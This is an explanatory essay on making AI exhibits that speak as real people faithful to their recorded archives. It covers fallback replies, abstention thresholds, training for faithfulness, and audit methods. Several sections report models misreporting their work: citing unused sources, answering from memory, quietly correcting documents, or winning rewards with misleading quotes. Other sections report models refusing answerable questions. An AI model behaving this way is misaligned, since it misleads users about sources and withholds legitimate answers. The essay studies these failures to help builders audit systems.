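Terms of service for chatbots commonly include a warning that answers may be wrong and that users should not treat them as professional advice. Whether this warning protects the expert depends on local law and on how serious the harm is. It does weaken the product, since people pay for the duplicate because they trust the expert, and the small print shows that she doesn't stand behind its answers.

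Retrieval would solve part of this. If the software could only quote the expert's published advice, with its date, every answer would at least be advice she had given to someone. It could still be out of date or wrong for a particular client. For questions the archive doesn't cover, Stevens's plan from the 1990s to send them to the expert in person still looks sensible.

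## What systems do when the record holds no answer

Forwarding a question to the expert works only while the expert is alive and willing to reply. Otherwise, the system has to respond to a question it can't answer, and the right response depends on why it can't.

Suppose the harbour pilot recorded his clips in 2014 and died in 2019. When the interviewer asked whose fault the collision was, he said on camera that he would rather not discuss it. Visitors could run into four kinds of gap.

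| Why the visitor gets no answer | Example | An honest reply |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody asked him | "Did you ever want to be a captain?" | "The interviewer didn't ask him that." |
| He declined to say | "Whose fault was the collision?" | The clip in which he declines |
| He answered, but the software missed the clip | "Were you scared that night?" | "The search found nothing. Try asking another way." |
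| It concerns something after his time | "Do you like the new bridge?" | "The bridge opened in 2023. He died in 2019." |

These cases all look the same to a visitor, and the software may not distinguish them either, since it may detect only that no clip scored well enough to play.

Builders can separate two of these cases in advance. If they link the pilot's refusal to the question that prompted it, the software can play it like any other answer, and visitors will hear him make the choice that Pearl wants to protect. If they give the software the dates of his recordings and death, it can recognize many questions about later events. It is harder to tell whether the interviewer never asked the question or the software missed the clip. The software could check a list of the interviewer's questions, but a search that missed the clip may well miss the question too. A careful reply is true either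 way, such as "The search found no recording in which he answers that."

A visitor can also ask two questions at once, such as whether the pilot was scared that night and whether he likes the new bridge. If the record answers only one, refusing both would withhold an answer he did give. *When the Knowledge Runs Out* (2026), a preliminary evaluation, examines how language models handle questions that a source only partly covers.

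### A false "I don't know"

Many systems have the person deliver the fallback reply. Suppose a visitor asks the pilot whether he was scared, and the software misses the clip about the collision and plays one in which he says "I don't know". He did know, and he had told the interviewer, so his own words, played in answer to this question, make a false statement about his memory.

The same "I don't know" clip is usually false when nobody had asked the speaker that question. The pilot, for example, surely knew whether he had ever wanted to be a captain. This matters most for witnesses. If a visitor asks a survivor whether a particular guard was at the ramp, "I don't know" is evidence that a defence lawyer might use.

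*RoleMRC* (2025), a set of training and test dialogues for role-playing models, distinguishes two kinds of refusal. The character says either that the passages don't contain a direct answer or that the question is beyond the character's knowledge and skills. An archive can support the first statement but rarely the second, because people know a great deal that they never record.

While a witness is alive, builders can avoid the problem by filming a different line, such as "The computer can't find an answer of mine to that," which is true for all four gaps. Gutter's system first responds with a request to repeat the question, which can't be false because it asserts nothing.

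### The other replies

| Reply | Is it true? | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded "I don't know" | Only if the person didn't know | Otherwise the person seems to make a false claim |
| Silence | It claims nothing | Visitors may think the machine has broken |
| Change of subject | It claims nothing about the question | Visitors may take the new clip as the answer, or the person as evasive |
| A narrator outside the character | Yes, if the narrator describes only the search | It interrupts the conversation |
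| The nearest passage, labelled as such | Yes, if the label is clear | Visitors may ignore the label |
| A generated guess | Perhaps, but nobody vouches for it | It is invented testimony |

Nobody seems to have compared these replies by testing them with museum visitors. The ranking is therefore based on argument, apart from evidence from the Workers' Museum pilot, where people tired of repeated refusals.

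A narrator seems the best default because it can tell the visitor what happened without attributing anything to the pilot, then offer the nearest clip along with the question that prompted it. If a visitor asks whether the pilot was afraid that night, "I was never afraid of the river" is worth hearing as long as the narrator first says that the pilot was talking about the river in general.

Only a generated guess gives the visitor an answer in the person's voice. Roosevelt's historical parallels are a careful version of this, but they still produce opinions he never gave. Even a generated refusal can be invented testimony. In *Staying In Character*, Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built characters from novels and told the model to admit, in the character's voice, when it lacked the information to answer. This is harmless for a fictional character like Inspector Lestrade. But if a model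 has a real survivor say "I never learned what became of him," it has made a claim about her life. Tang and colleagues discourage using their system to simulate real people.

### When an answer is worth the risk

A system that never gave a doubtful answer would hardly speak, so builders have to decide how much doubt to accept. Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025), in *Honesty over Accuracy*, use a simple rule. A right answer is worth 1, silence is worth 0, and a wrong answer costs λ. If the probability of being right is *p*, then answering is worth, on average,

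*p* − λ(1 − *p*).

This is greater than 0, the value of silence, only when *p* is greater than λ/(1 + λ).

If λ is 1, a wrong answer cancels out one right answer and the threshold is 1/2, so the system should answer whenever it is more likely to be right than wrong. If λ is 9, a wrong answer cancels out nine right ones and the threshold is 9/10. A museum might use λ = 1 for questions about the pilot's favourite food, and 9 or much more for questions about who caused the collision.

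In an invented example with 100 questions, the best available clip has a 95 percent chance of being right for 40 of them, a 70 percent chance for 30, and a 30 percent chance for the other 30.

| Policy | Answered | Right | Wrong | Score if λ = 1 | Score if λ = 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always answer | 100 | 68 | 32 | 36 | −220 |
| Answer above 50% | 70 | 59 | 11 | 48 | −40 |
| Answer above 90% | 40 | 38 | 2 | 36 | 20 |
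| Never answer | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Raising the threshold from 50 to 90 percent prevents nine wrong answers but also loses 21 right ones. With the same archive, visitors now get answers to 40 questions instead of 70. In the 30 lost cases, the clip was probably right but fell short of the 90 percent threshold. By this rule, the stricter setting of Gutter's system, which lost about one good clip for each wrong one it blocked, is worth using only if λ is above 1.

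The rule treats the fallback reply as harmless, which isn't true if that reply is a false "I don't know". If each fallback carries a penalty of *c*, the threshold falls to (λ − *c*)/(1 + λ). With λ = 9 and *c* = 4, it drops from 90 percent to 50 percent. A misleading fallback therefore gives builders a reason to play doubtful clips more often, but they would do better to change the fallback.

The rule also needs a realistic estimate of *p*, and a model's own estimate may be poor. In *RefusalBench*, Muhamed, Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) asked models how confident they were. The models reported maximum confidence for more than 73 percent of their responses, though only 40 to 69 percent were correct. A museum could get a better estimate from its logs by counting how often staff judged clips with a given score suitable.

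Some current benchmarks already score models this way. *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, Artificial Analysis' test of factual recall, in effect sets λ to 1. Claude Fable 5.2 leads with 79 percent of answers right and a net score of 67, which implies that about 12 percent were wrong. With λ = 9, the same answers would score about −29, worse than saying nothing. Other models are far more cautious. Of the questions that Gemini 4 models don't get right, they answer only 4 percent wrongly and decline or partly answer the rest. A year earlier, the lowest such figure that Artificial Analysis (2025) reported was 28 percent, on a somewhat different set of questions.

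The best models can now very reliably decline to answer when they lack a fact. A constrained system needs a different skill, detecting when the passages it is given don't contain the answer.

### Noticing that the passages fall short

Search software makes this harder, because it normally returns the closest-matching passages whether or not any of them answers the question. Passages that don't answer it can be worse than none. Chen, Hua and Xiao (2026), in *Relevance Is Not Sufficient Evidence*, cite an experiment by Joren and colleagues in which wrong answers rose from 10.2 percent with no passages to 66.1 percent with passages that didn't contain enough information.

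Studies from 2025 found that models are poor at declining to answer in general. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on 20 datasets, which included questions with false premises and questions nobody can answer. Training models to reason step by step made them 24 percent worse at abstaining, on average. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) found that such models' internal states often indicated that a problem had no solution, but their responses still didn't state this.

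Muhamed and colleagues studied the case closest to a constrained system. They took questions that models could answer from given passages and damaged the material in 176 ways, for example by removing the key fact or adding a contradiction. The models had to answer or refuse, and a refusal counted only if it gave the correct reason. The best score was 73 percent with one document and 47 percent with several.

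Because of that strict rule, the scores understate how often models detected that something was wrong. But a museum also needs the reason, because it determines which of the four honest replies is correct. GPT-4o failed to refuse only 4.3 percent of the questions it should have refused, but it often misidentified the reason. It also refused more than 60 percent of the questions it could have answered.

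Chen and colleagues ran a similar test on twelve small open models, using 300 questions whose passages held the answer and 300 whose passages didn't. They told each model to reply "unanswerable" when the passages lacked the answer. The models still answered between 40 and 99 percent of the unanswerable questions, and refused up to 30 percent of the answerable ones. A large commercial model would probably do better, but a museum that runs its exhibit on its own computer might well choose a small one.

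#### A search tool that can refuse

Builders can also change what the search returns to the model. Chandradevan, Ghosh and Selvendran (2026), in *Search Engines Never Say No*, gave seven models 557 questions and a searchable copy of Wikipedia, then deleted the articles containing the answers. By default, the search returned the nearest remaining passages. In other runs, it returned a short message that it had found no reliable results and that the index might not contain the information.

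With the message, three of the models (two versions of Qwen3 and Claude Haiku 4.5) declined 84 percent of questions, up from 24 percent, and wrong answers fell from about 65 to 10 percent. Haiku declined even more often when the message also suggested answering "unknown". But when the search returned the nearest passages with a low-confidence warning, the models declined hardly more often than without the warning. This is a reason not to rely on a label to make a model careful with the nearest passage, although human visitors may respond differently.

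The message had almost no effect on the strongest models. Claude Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 declined to answer only 3 percent of the questions and answered the rest from memory, getting 39 percent of all questions right. Instructions in the system prompt worked better, but the two models still declined only 17 percent of the questions.

Answering from memory is reasonable for trivia, where a right answer is useful wherever it comes from. But a system that speaks as Roosevelt and answers from memory would attribute to him words drawn from whatever the model absorbed about him in training. The model has no information about the pilot and would therefore have to make up the pilot's answers. So it isn't safe to assume a more capable model will keep to the archive more strictly.

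In these runs the researchers told the search tool which questions had no answer. A real exhibit has to detect them, and for models that obey the message, this is now the least reliable step. A simple detector based on search scores, set to block no more than about 5 percent of answerable questions, caught only 16 to 37 percent of the unanswerable ones. A language model acting as judge caught 61 to 71 percent but blocked about a third of the answerable ones.

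Requiring a model to search its records can make it more likely to answer unanswerable questions. *MIRAGE* (Liu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) tested models on charts and screenshots from earlier in a long conversation, using 100 answerable questions and 100 matching unanswerable ones. GPT-5 answered 19 to 25 percent of the unanswerable questions. Qwen3-VL-30B, an open model, answered 20 percent of them late in the conversation, but about 96 percent when it had to search its records first. The required search also made it better at finding the right source for answerable questions.

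### Declining in character

A model playing a person is also likely to answer because its training data usually covers things the person couldn't have known. In *Concept Incongruence*, Bai, Peng and colleagues (2025) had models play 100 historical figures who died between 1890 and 1993 and asked them about American presidents. When asked about presidents after the character's death, Llama 3.1 8B declined to answer 19 percent of the time and Claude 3.7 Sonnet 10 percent. Some characters declined and then answered anyway. Marie Curie, asked about the 46th president, said she didn't know, then added, "Let me ask my husband. Oh, he told me it's Joe Biden."

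Telling Llama the year of the character's death and instructing it to compare dates raised its rate of declining to answer by about 75 percentage points. This also made Llama less accurate about presidents the character could have known.

A model often recognizes that its character wouldn't know about something but answers questions about it anyway. *CHARM* (Han, Park and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 40 real and fictional characters from five cultural regions. It asked whether the character had heard of something modern or from another story world. Separately, it asked a factual multiple-choice question about the same thing, with "I cannot answer that question" as an option. GPT-5.5 correctly denied knowledge 87 percent of the time but chose not to answer only 45 percent of the time. Gemini 3.5 Flash did best, at 94 and 64 percent. A museum's character may therefore pass when staff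 ask "Do you know what a smartphone is?" and still answer when a visitor asks who makes the iPhone.

Newer models are better at holding back information the prompt marks as off limits. Zhang (2026), in *The Curse of Knowledge in Role-Playing Language Models*, wrote scenes in which a game character is present while others speak in a language the character doesn't understand, or too quietly for the character to hear. The model playing the character could read the speech. Zhang measured how often the character repeated the secret and used a second version of each scene, with a different secret, to correct for lucky guesses. Eleven open models leaked the secret in 67 to 72 percent of replies after that correction, while GPT-6 Sol, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Grok 4.7 leaked it in 1 percent or less.

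That restraint can be fragile. Rearranging the prompt, without changing what the character could hear, raised Gemini 3.1 Pro's rate from 0 to 21 percent. Giving the model only what the character could perceive was the dependable fix. An exhibit with several survivors can do the same by searching only the speaker's own testimony. But this can't remove what the model learned in training, which is where Curie's knowledge of Joe Biden came from.

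Tang and colleagues show how much the choice of material matters. They wrote 4,386 multiple-choice questions about characters in eight novels. Some were about facts the character could know at that point in the story, and others were about facts only other characters knew. All the systems below used GPT-5 mini.

| What the model could consult | Right when the character could know | Declined when the character couldn't |
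|---|---|---|
| A character description only | 36% | 38% |
| Passages from the whole book | 64% | 10% |
| The character's own scenes and known facts | 68% | 81% |
| The character's own scenes, without the known facts | 11% | 93% |

Ordinary retrieval made the characters better informed but much worse at admitting ignorance. Restricting what the system could look up fixed both problems. However, the test is biased toward the restricted system, because the researchers' labels for who knew what determined both the correct answers and the material it could look up. The character in the last row has the opposite problem and declines almost every question, including those he knows the answer to.

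### Training a model to decline

If instructions don't work, developers can train the model to behave this way. *Character-LLM* (2023) added "protective scenes" to a character's training. In these scenes, someone keeps asking about things the character couldn't know, and the character responds with bewilderment. A small number of scenes was enough for the characters to deflect new questions of this type.

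R-tuning, a more general method, finds questions that a model gets wrong and trains it to answer them with "I don't know". *Do Retrieval Augmented Language Models Know When They Don't Know?* (2025) applies it to models that search, along with a variant that includes retrieved passages in the training examples. Chen and colleagues object that such training teaches a model the limits of its own knowledge, not the limits of the passages. Those limits can be very different for a system that speaks as a real person. A model may have learned from biographies what Roosevelt ate for breakfast, even if nothing in the archive mentions it.

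The usual way of grading models also discourages them from declining to answer. When a wrong answer and "I don't know" both score 0, λ is 0 and a guess can only help. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) finds this incentive in many influential tests. Mohamadi and colleagues tried to counteract it by telling eleven leading models of 2025 that a wrong answer would lose them up to 100 points. The models typically still declined less than 1 percent of the time and got more than 10 percent wrong.

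Making the penalty part of the training itself worked. A small model, Qwen3.5-4B, trained on difficult mathematics problems with λ = 0, got 11.4 percent wrong and almost never declined. With λ = 1, it got 6.25 percent wrong and still solved 87.6 percent. With λ = 10, it got only 2.75 percent wrong but declined 34 percent. On logic puzzles, an even smaller model trained with λ = 20 declined everything.

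A museum would probably want different confidence thresholds for different questions, and training a separate model for each would be expensive. *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) trains one model to state its confidence with each answer, and rewards it for both accuracy and realistic confidence. The builder can pick the threshold after training, setting it higher for questions about a guard than for questions about food.

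All these methods can make a system refuse questions it could have answered. In *LIT-RAGBench* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4 correctly declined every question whose sources contradicted each other, but Claude models were also among the most likely to refuse answerable questions. Some role-play tests treat unnecessary refusals and unsupported answers as equally bad. The scoring guide in *MOA* (2025), for example, gives zero both to a character who answers beyond their knowledge and to one who refuses a question within it. Equal scoring is sensible for a game, but when an AI speaks for a survivor, an invented memory is worse than an unnecessary refusal, provided the refusal doesn't imply that she never spoke about the subject.

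A system can also try again after it refuses. When Mohamadi and colleagues asked the λ = 1 puzzle model again each time it declined, its accuracy rose from 77.5 to 92.5 percent. If an exhibit's quick search fails, the exhibit could likewise run a slower search through every transcript before the narrator speaks. Visitors would then get some of the clips that the quick search missed, and "The interviewer didn't ask him that" would more often be true.

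## Training and checking fidelity to the source

Training can also change how a model responds when the archive does hold an answer. Developers have rewarded models for quoting exactly, making only supported claims and staying in character. An answer can earn all three rewards and still misrepresent the person, so anyone who lets a model compose a real person's answers also has to check them against the archive.

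### Rewards for quoting

*Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes* describes how DeepMind trained a model, GopherCite, to back up its answers with quotations from web pages. The researchers prompted an existing model to write such answers, had people pick out about 5,000 good ones, and trained the model to imitate them. After this supervised training, its quotations were word-perfect about 75 percent of the time, even without a restricted decoder.

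Next, people compared pairs of answers, and the researchers trained a *reward model* on 33,242 of these pairs to predict which answer a person would prefer. They used its scores to pick the best of up to 64 drafts and to guide reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many answers and becomes more likely to give the ones that score well.

Raters judged the best versions' answers both plausible and supported for 80 percent of 115 factual questions and 67 percent of 121 questions that needed an explanation. On the factual questions, picking the best of 64 drafts from the supervised model worked at least as well as reinforcement learning.

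A program can also do the scoring. Zhang, Marone and colleagues (2024), in *Verifiable by Design*, trained models to quote Wikipedia from memory, a method they call Quote-Tuning. A model wrote several answers to each question, and a program scored each answer *x* by how much of it appears word for word in Wikipedia:

QUIP(*x*) = (25-character sequences in *x* that appear in the source) / (all 25-character sequences in *x*)

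The researchers then trained the model to prefer the higher-scoring answer in pairs of similar length. Llama 2 7B's average score rose from 34.9 to 54.5 percent.

This score rewards copying, which is a poor substitute for fidelity. Suppose the source is the harbour pilot's four recorded answers. The sentence "I was never afraid of the other ships" contains 13 sequences of 25 characters, 4 of which appear in his answers, so it scores 31 percent even though he said the opposite. "The other ships scared me, not the river" is an accurate paraphrase but scores 0.

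The best models now quote almost perfectly when prompted to, so training for exact quotation matters less than it did. Keeping a model's own sentences to what the record supports is harder.

### Rewards for supported answers

Si, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Large Language Models to Maintain Contextual Faithfulness*, reward answers that agree with a supplied document, whatever words they use. Their method, CANOE, starts with 10,000 generated questions, each with a document and a known short answer. For each question, the model writes a group of *G* responses, and every response contains some reasoning, a long answer and a short one. A program gives each response up to three points:

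- one if the short answer exactly matches the known answer;
- one if the model can still reach the known answer when it sees the long answer in place of the document;
- one if the response follows the required format.

Training then adjusts the model π to maximise

*J* = E[ (1/*G*) Σ min(*wᵢAᵢ*, clip(*wᵢ*, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) *Aᵢ*) − β *D*(π ‖ π₀) ].

*Aᵢ* measures how well response *i* did compared with the rest of its group. If four responses earn 3, 3, 1 and 1 points, the mean is 2 and the standard deviation is 1, so the responses with 3 points get +1 and those with 1 point get −1. *wᵢ* is the probability of the response under the updated model divided by its probability before the update. The objective grows when good responses become more likely and bad ones less likely, but the clip function removes any further gain once *wᵢ* has moved more than ε away from 1. The last term penalizes drift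 from the original model, π₀, and β sets the size of the penalty. E is the average over all the questions.

Some of the training documents contain false facts, and the model is rewarded only for reporting what the document states. This training suits a witness's archive because a witness can be wrong about a date or describe something a model would rate as unlikely. Knowing the facts does little to help a model report a document that contradicts them. GPT-4o answered 96.3 percent of a set of common-knowledge questions correctly with no document, but only 47.5 percent when a document contradicted the facts and the correct answer was the one in the document.

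Training raised Llama 3 8B's average on 11 tests from 47.7 to 70.3, while GPT-4o, a much larger model, averaged 58.8. Part of that gain came from learning to answer in the exact form the scoring program expected. When Si and colleagues also accepted longer answers that contained the right one, training raised the average from 57.4 to 73.6. On the three tests with longer outputs, which are closest to what a museum needs, the share of responses with no unsupported statement rose by only 6 to 10 points.

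The reward for the long answer also doesn't penalize invented details. Suppose the question is whether the pilot was afraid, and the model writes, "Yes, I was frightened. I kept thinking of my wife at home." A reader can still tell that he was afraid, so the answer earns full points even though the model invented the wife.

Other methods check the evidence more directly. In *MedAgent-R1* (2026), a medical model is rewarded for a correct answer only if the passages it cites imply its claims. *GRACE* (2026) shows why this condition is useful. Rewarding a small model only for correct answers made it more accurate but lowered its faithfulness score from 67.7 to 63.6. Also rewarding each reasoning step for keeping to the document improved both accuracy and faithfulness.

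*DR Tulu* (2025), which trains a model to write research reports, calculates the citation part of its reward as 0.6 × *F* + 0.4 × *V*. *F* measures both whether each claim's citations support it and whether they are relevant, and *V* is the share of citations that point to a real passage. A report whose citations all point to real passages but support none of its claims would still score at least 0.4 out of 1 on this part.

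### How closely models keep to a document

In the FACTS Grounding test, models write long answers based only on a supplied document of up to about 32,000 tokens. An answer fails if it evades the question or makes even one unsupported claim. In December 2025, Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues reported in *The FACTS Leaderboard* that Gemini 2.5 Pro had the best score, 74.2 percent. By March 2026, GPT-5.2 led with 76.17 percent, according to the newsletter The Aggregate Digest. A search found no later result, and the newest models may well do better.

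The scores look low partly because an answer passes only if every claim in it is supported. If an answer makes five claims and each has an independent 95 percent chance of being supported, the answer passes 77 percent of the time. Zhang and colleagues scored individual claims instead in their 2026 test on clinical guidelines. For three GPT models, more than 92.5 percent of claims were supported somewhere in the text the models had read.

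Models can do much better on a narrow task when given the right passage. *MAM-AI* (2026) describes an assistant for nurses and midwives in Zanzibar. The researchers gave models the correct medical passage and checked 2,989 answers under each of three prompts. A very large Qwen model contradicted or went beyond the passage in 0.97 to 3.71 percent of answers, depending on the prompt. Gemma 4, which is small enough to run on a phone, did about as well.

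That result is encouraging for a museum that wants to run its exhibit on its own computer. But the right passage was always available, so the result doesn't show how Gemma 4 would respond to a question about the pilot's wife.

*Emergent Unfaithfulness* (2026) tested whether models accurately report documents they disagree with. When asked directly, Claude Sonnet failed to report about a third of them as written, even though they were in an official-sounding style. When it reasoned step by step first, only about 10 percent of its responses were faithful, and it often treated the document as a parody or a thought experiment.

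This could damage testimony. If a survivor gave a date that historians dispute, the model might quietly correct it, and visitors would never learn that she remembered it differently. If her story was true but sounded improbable, the model might cast doubt on it in her own voice.

### When an accurate quotation misleads

GopherCite's raters saw the question, the answer, the quotation and the title of the page it came from, but not the rest of the page. The reward model's input also left out the rest of the page. If a model trained this way cut the pilot's "I was never afraid of the river" to "I was never afraid", its answer should score well, because nothing in the reward model's input would reveal the cut.

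*Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes* includes examples of false answers supported by quotes. When asked what firemen do to houses containing controversial books, GopherCite answered "burn them" and quoted a description of the novel *Fahrenheit 451*. Raters marked the answer plausible and supported. On a set of questions designed to elicit false answers, 59 percent of GopherCite's responses were plausible and supported, but only 22 percent were truthful and informative.

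Adding more quotations doesn't ensure fidelity to the source. *Cited but Not Verified* (2026) compared AI research agents and found that the companies whose models cited most had the least accurate citations. GPT-5 mini produced the most citations, and between 39 and 59 percent of the OpenAI models' cited claims passed a fact-check, compared with 77 percent for Claude Opus 4.5. The comparison covers only three companies, and its models are now old, but it is a good reason not to reward a model for the number of clips it cites.

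GopherCite's developers suggested having a second model look for quotations that undercut the first model's claim. On the open web, that search could go on indefinitely. But one person's archive is small enough for the second model to read in full, and it would soon find "I was afraid of the other ships". Developers could also show the reward model the whole clip and the interviewer's question, not just the quotation.

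### When a consistent character is wrong

A visitor may trust a character who never contradicts himself, and developers can train for that too. Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Consistently Simulating Human Personas with Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning*, wanted simulated patients, students and conversation partners for testing other AI systems. Their simulated patients had a habit of recovering from depression after a few kind words. The researchers wrote a persona *P* for each character, and another language model judged whether each of the character's *T* lines fitted it:

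consistency = (1/*T*) Σ *J*(*P*, *rₜ*)

*J* is 1 if line *rₜ* fits the persona and 0 if it doesn't. Rewarding Llama 3.1 8B for lines that fit raised its consistency by 58.5 percent in open conversation, 20.6 percent for students and 37.6 percent for patients. The reward and the main test used the same measure, so some improvement was almost certain, but people who read ten of the new dialogues also found them more consistent.

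The measure compares the character with a description that someone wrote. If a curator describes the pilot as "a fearless man of the river", a character who tells every visitor that he was never frightened scores a perfect 1. A character who repeats the pilot's own words, "I was frightened, more for the deckhand than for myself", loses points, and training would gradually stop the character from saying them.

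Consistency within a conversation is even weaker evidence of fidelity to the source. Before this training, the model almost never contradicted its own earlier lines in open conversation, scoring 0.992 out of 1, but it steadily departed from the persona description, scoring only 0.619 for fit.

Real people are also inconsistent. Lee's grandmother gave three birth years, and Dennett changed his mind about machines. A model trained for consistency would probably settle on one birth year and one opinion. Abdulhai and colleagues acknowledge that their method may penalize justified changes of view, and they warn against treating a consistent persona as a faithful picture of real people. The method is still a clear improvement for their own purpose, such as simulating a patient who stays depressed for the whole session.

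Builders could replace the written persona with the archive and reward each line for fitting what the person said. This would again reward supported answers, so it would have the weaknesses already described.

### How to audit a system

Since no reward guarantees fidelity, a museum needs to test the finished system. Renze's audit of her generated memoir had to search a whole life's papers for each scene. The job is easier when the system has a fixed archive:

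1. Freeze the archive and the software.
2. Write questions with known answers, known gaps and false premises.
3. Split each answer into separate claims.
4. Check exact wording, support and context separately.
5. Have people who know the archive rate the answers.
6. Log the source of every sentence.
7. Repeat the audit after every change of model.

The museum has to freeze everything that can alter an answer, including the transcripts, the search index, the prompt, the confidence thresholds and the exact version of the language model. Otherwise, visitors may use a different system from the one the museum tested.

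Test questions work best when asked twice, once with the answer in the source and once without it. *Rethinking Faithfulness in LLMs* (2026) gives a model the same question with two nearly identical documents, only one of which contains the key information. An auditor could ask how old a deckhand mentioned in the archive was, delete "He was nineteen" from a copy of the archive, and ask again using that copy. A system that gives an age both times isn't relying on the archive.

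Archives also contain contradictions. FaithEval, a test that *Thomson* (2026) describes, has 2,400 questions whose documents lack a necessary detail and 1,500 whose documents conflict. When the documents conflict, the model has to report the conflict instead of choosing one answer. If someone asks when Lee's grandmother was born, a faithful system gives all three years.

To test the response to a false premise, the auditor might ask the pilot, "What did your wife say when you got home?" No clip mentions a wife, so any reply that accepts she existed fails. Some questions should come from visitors or people who haven't read the archive, because those who know it well tend to ask questions that it covers.

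**Splitting answers into claims** lets an auditor catch a false statement that appears alongside a true one. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) describes an established method, FActScore, that breaks a text into single facts and checks each against a source. "I was frightened for the deckhand, who was nineteen" contains two claims. Each claim must make sense alone, so the auditor writes "the deckhand was nineteen" rather than "he was nineteen", which could seem to be about the pilot.

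The three checks catch different mistakes. A string match checks that quotations are exact, and a second model or a person can judge whether the source supports the answer. To check context, someone has to read or watch the whole clip, including the interviewer's question, and decide whether it means the same thing as a reply to the visitor.

It helps to record the type of each mistake. *How Are Citations Wrong?* (2026) sorts errors in scientific citations into categories, several of which also apply to an archive.

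| Error | What the system might have the pilot say |
|---|---|
| Wrong number | "The deckhand was eighteen." |
| Opposite | "I was afraid of the river." |
| Too general | "I was frightened every night I worked." |
| Too specific | "It was only the tankers that I feared." |
| Partly supported | "I was frightened, and I thought of my wife." |
| No support | "Her captain apologised to me." |

These categories don't cover omissions. The answer "Yes, I was frightened" contains no error, but it leaves out the deckhand. In a separate test on pictures, Cheng and colleagues had people list beforehand the facts that a good answer must include. An auditor could do the same and list the deckhand for any question about the pilot's fear.

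#### Who should judge

A language model can rate thousands of answers cheaply, but it may miss many that the source doesn't support. Cheng and colleagues compared possible judges for FACTS Grounding with human ratings of 320 answers. Their figures imply that people found 68 of the answers unsupported, and that Gemini 2.5 Flash, one of the two judges chosen, passed 35 of those. GPT-5, the other judge, passed only 22 of the 68 but failed 69 of the 252 answers that people had found supported.

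In *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards*, Tamber, Bao and colleagues (2025) likewise found that automatic methods struggled to detect unsupported statements. Newer automatic judges are probably better, and the one that Zhang and colleagues tested agreed with people about as well as people agreed with each other. But that judge compared claims with short medical quotations, which are easier to interpret than an old man's memories.

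Programs that score how similar two texts look are a worse choice than human raters for checking fidelity. *Response drift across frontier large language models* found that these programs understated differences between models by a factor of up to 28 compared with what human raters perceived. They can miss a reversal of meaning, because "I was afraid" and "I was never afraid" look very similar.

The human raters should know the archive well. A careful rater who doesn't can check a claim against a clip, but probably won't know that the pilot told the story differently on another day. Two people should rate each answer independently, and the museum should publish how often the raters disagree.

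#### What to log

For a recorded answer, it is enough to log the visitor's question, the clip, the clip's score and the question the interviewer originally asked.

Composed answers are harder to trace because the software can record which passages it gave the model, but not which of them the model used. Asking the model isn't reliable. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (2024) points out that a model can answer from memory, then find a document that happens to match and cite it. The citation is correct even though the answer didn't come from that document. If the digital Roosevelt did this, his log would show no problem until he answered from memory with something that wasn't in the archive.

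*OmniTrace* (2026) tested such citations by hiding the cited material and measuring how much worse the answer became. For Qwen2.5-Omni, hiding passages chosen by a separate tracing method worsened the answer 1.7 times as much as hiding the passages the model cited for documents, and 3.1 times as much for audio. This suggests that the model often cited material it barely used. It cited a valid source in 82 percent of responses about documents, but in only 38 percent about audio and 31 percent about video. Of 120 audio responses that gave a time span, 32 copied the example in the instructions.

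Most interview archives are audio or video, so a builder would do better to give the model timed transcripts and have ordinary software record the times. The log should also identify the exact passage. In *Explicit Evidence Grounding via Structured Inline Citation Generation* (2026), Qwen scored 58 and 49 out of 100 in two setups for citing the right documents, but only 6 and 24 for finding the right words within them.

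A museum also has to keep its logs long enough for someone to use them. The Roosevelt exhibit keeps its logs for at most 30 days, so an auditor who arrived in the autumn could not examine the answers its first visitors heard in July. The museum could delete the recordings of visitors' voices and keep the text.

#### Why a newer model needs a new audit

A newer model can be worse at keeping to a source document. On FACTS Grounding, GPT-5 scored 69.6 percent and its successor, GPT-5.1, scored 50.0. Gemini 3 Pro scored 69.0, five points below Gemini 2.5 Pro, though it was much better at recalling facts from memory. In the Zanzibar tests, changing the prompt moved each Gemma model's error rate by less than a percentage point, while the older Gemma 3n made about twice as many errors as Gemma 4.

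The museum should reuse some old questions each time, so it can compare results, and add some new ones. If builders keep adjusting a system until it passes the same 300 questions, the score will no longer show how well it handles other questions.

### Two rates and a sample size

An audit of this kind should report at least two figures. The first is *claim precision*, which other studies often call faithfulness, as *MÖVE* (2026), a set of tests for German public services, does:

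claim precision = (claims that the archive supports) / (all claims in the answers)

If 300 answers contain 1,500 claims and the archive supports 1,470 of them, claim precision is 98 percent. But the 30 unsupported claims could be spread over 30 answers, in which case one answer in ten would contain an unsupported claim. The museum should therefore also report the share of answers that contain at least one.

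The second figure is the *false-match rate*:

false-match rate = (passages played or quoted that don't answer the question) / (all passages played or quoted as answers)

If a system answers 200 questions with clips and 24 of the clips don't fit, its false-match rate is 12 percent. When the archive can't answer a question, any clip offered as an answer is a false match, so auditors should score these questions separately, by the share that the system answered with a clip.

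A system can improve both rates by hardly answering anything, since a vague reply such as "It was a difficult night" is unlikely to be wrong. The audit should therefore also report how many answerable questions got a proper answer.

#### The rule of three

Suppose an audit finds no failures at all. The true failure rate could still be above zero, because the sample may have been lucky. If the true rate is *p*, the chance of *n* independent answers with no failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95 percent upper bound is the rate at which such luck would have only a 5 percent chance:

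(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *p* is about 3/*n*. With 300 clean answers, the audit supports a failure rate below about 1 percent.

| Answers checked | Upper bound with no failures | Upper bound with one failure |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | 14.9% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 4.7% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 1.6% |
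| 1,000 | 0.3% | 0.5% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 0.2% |

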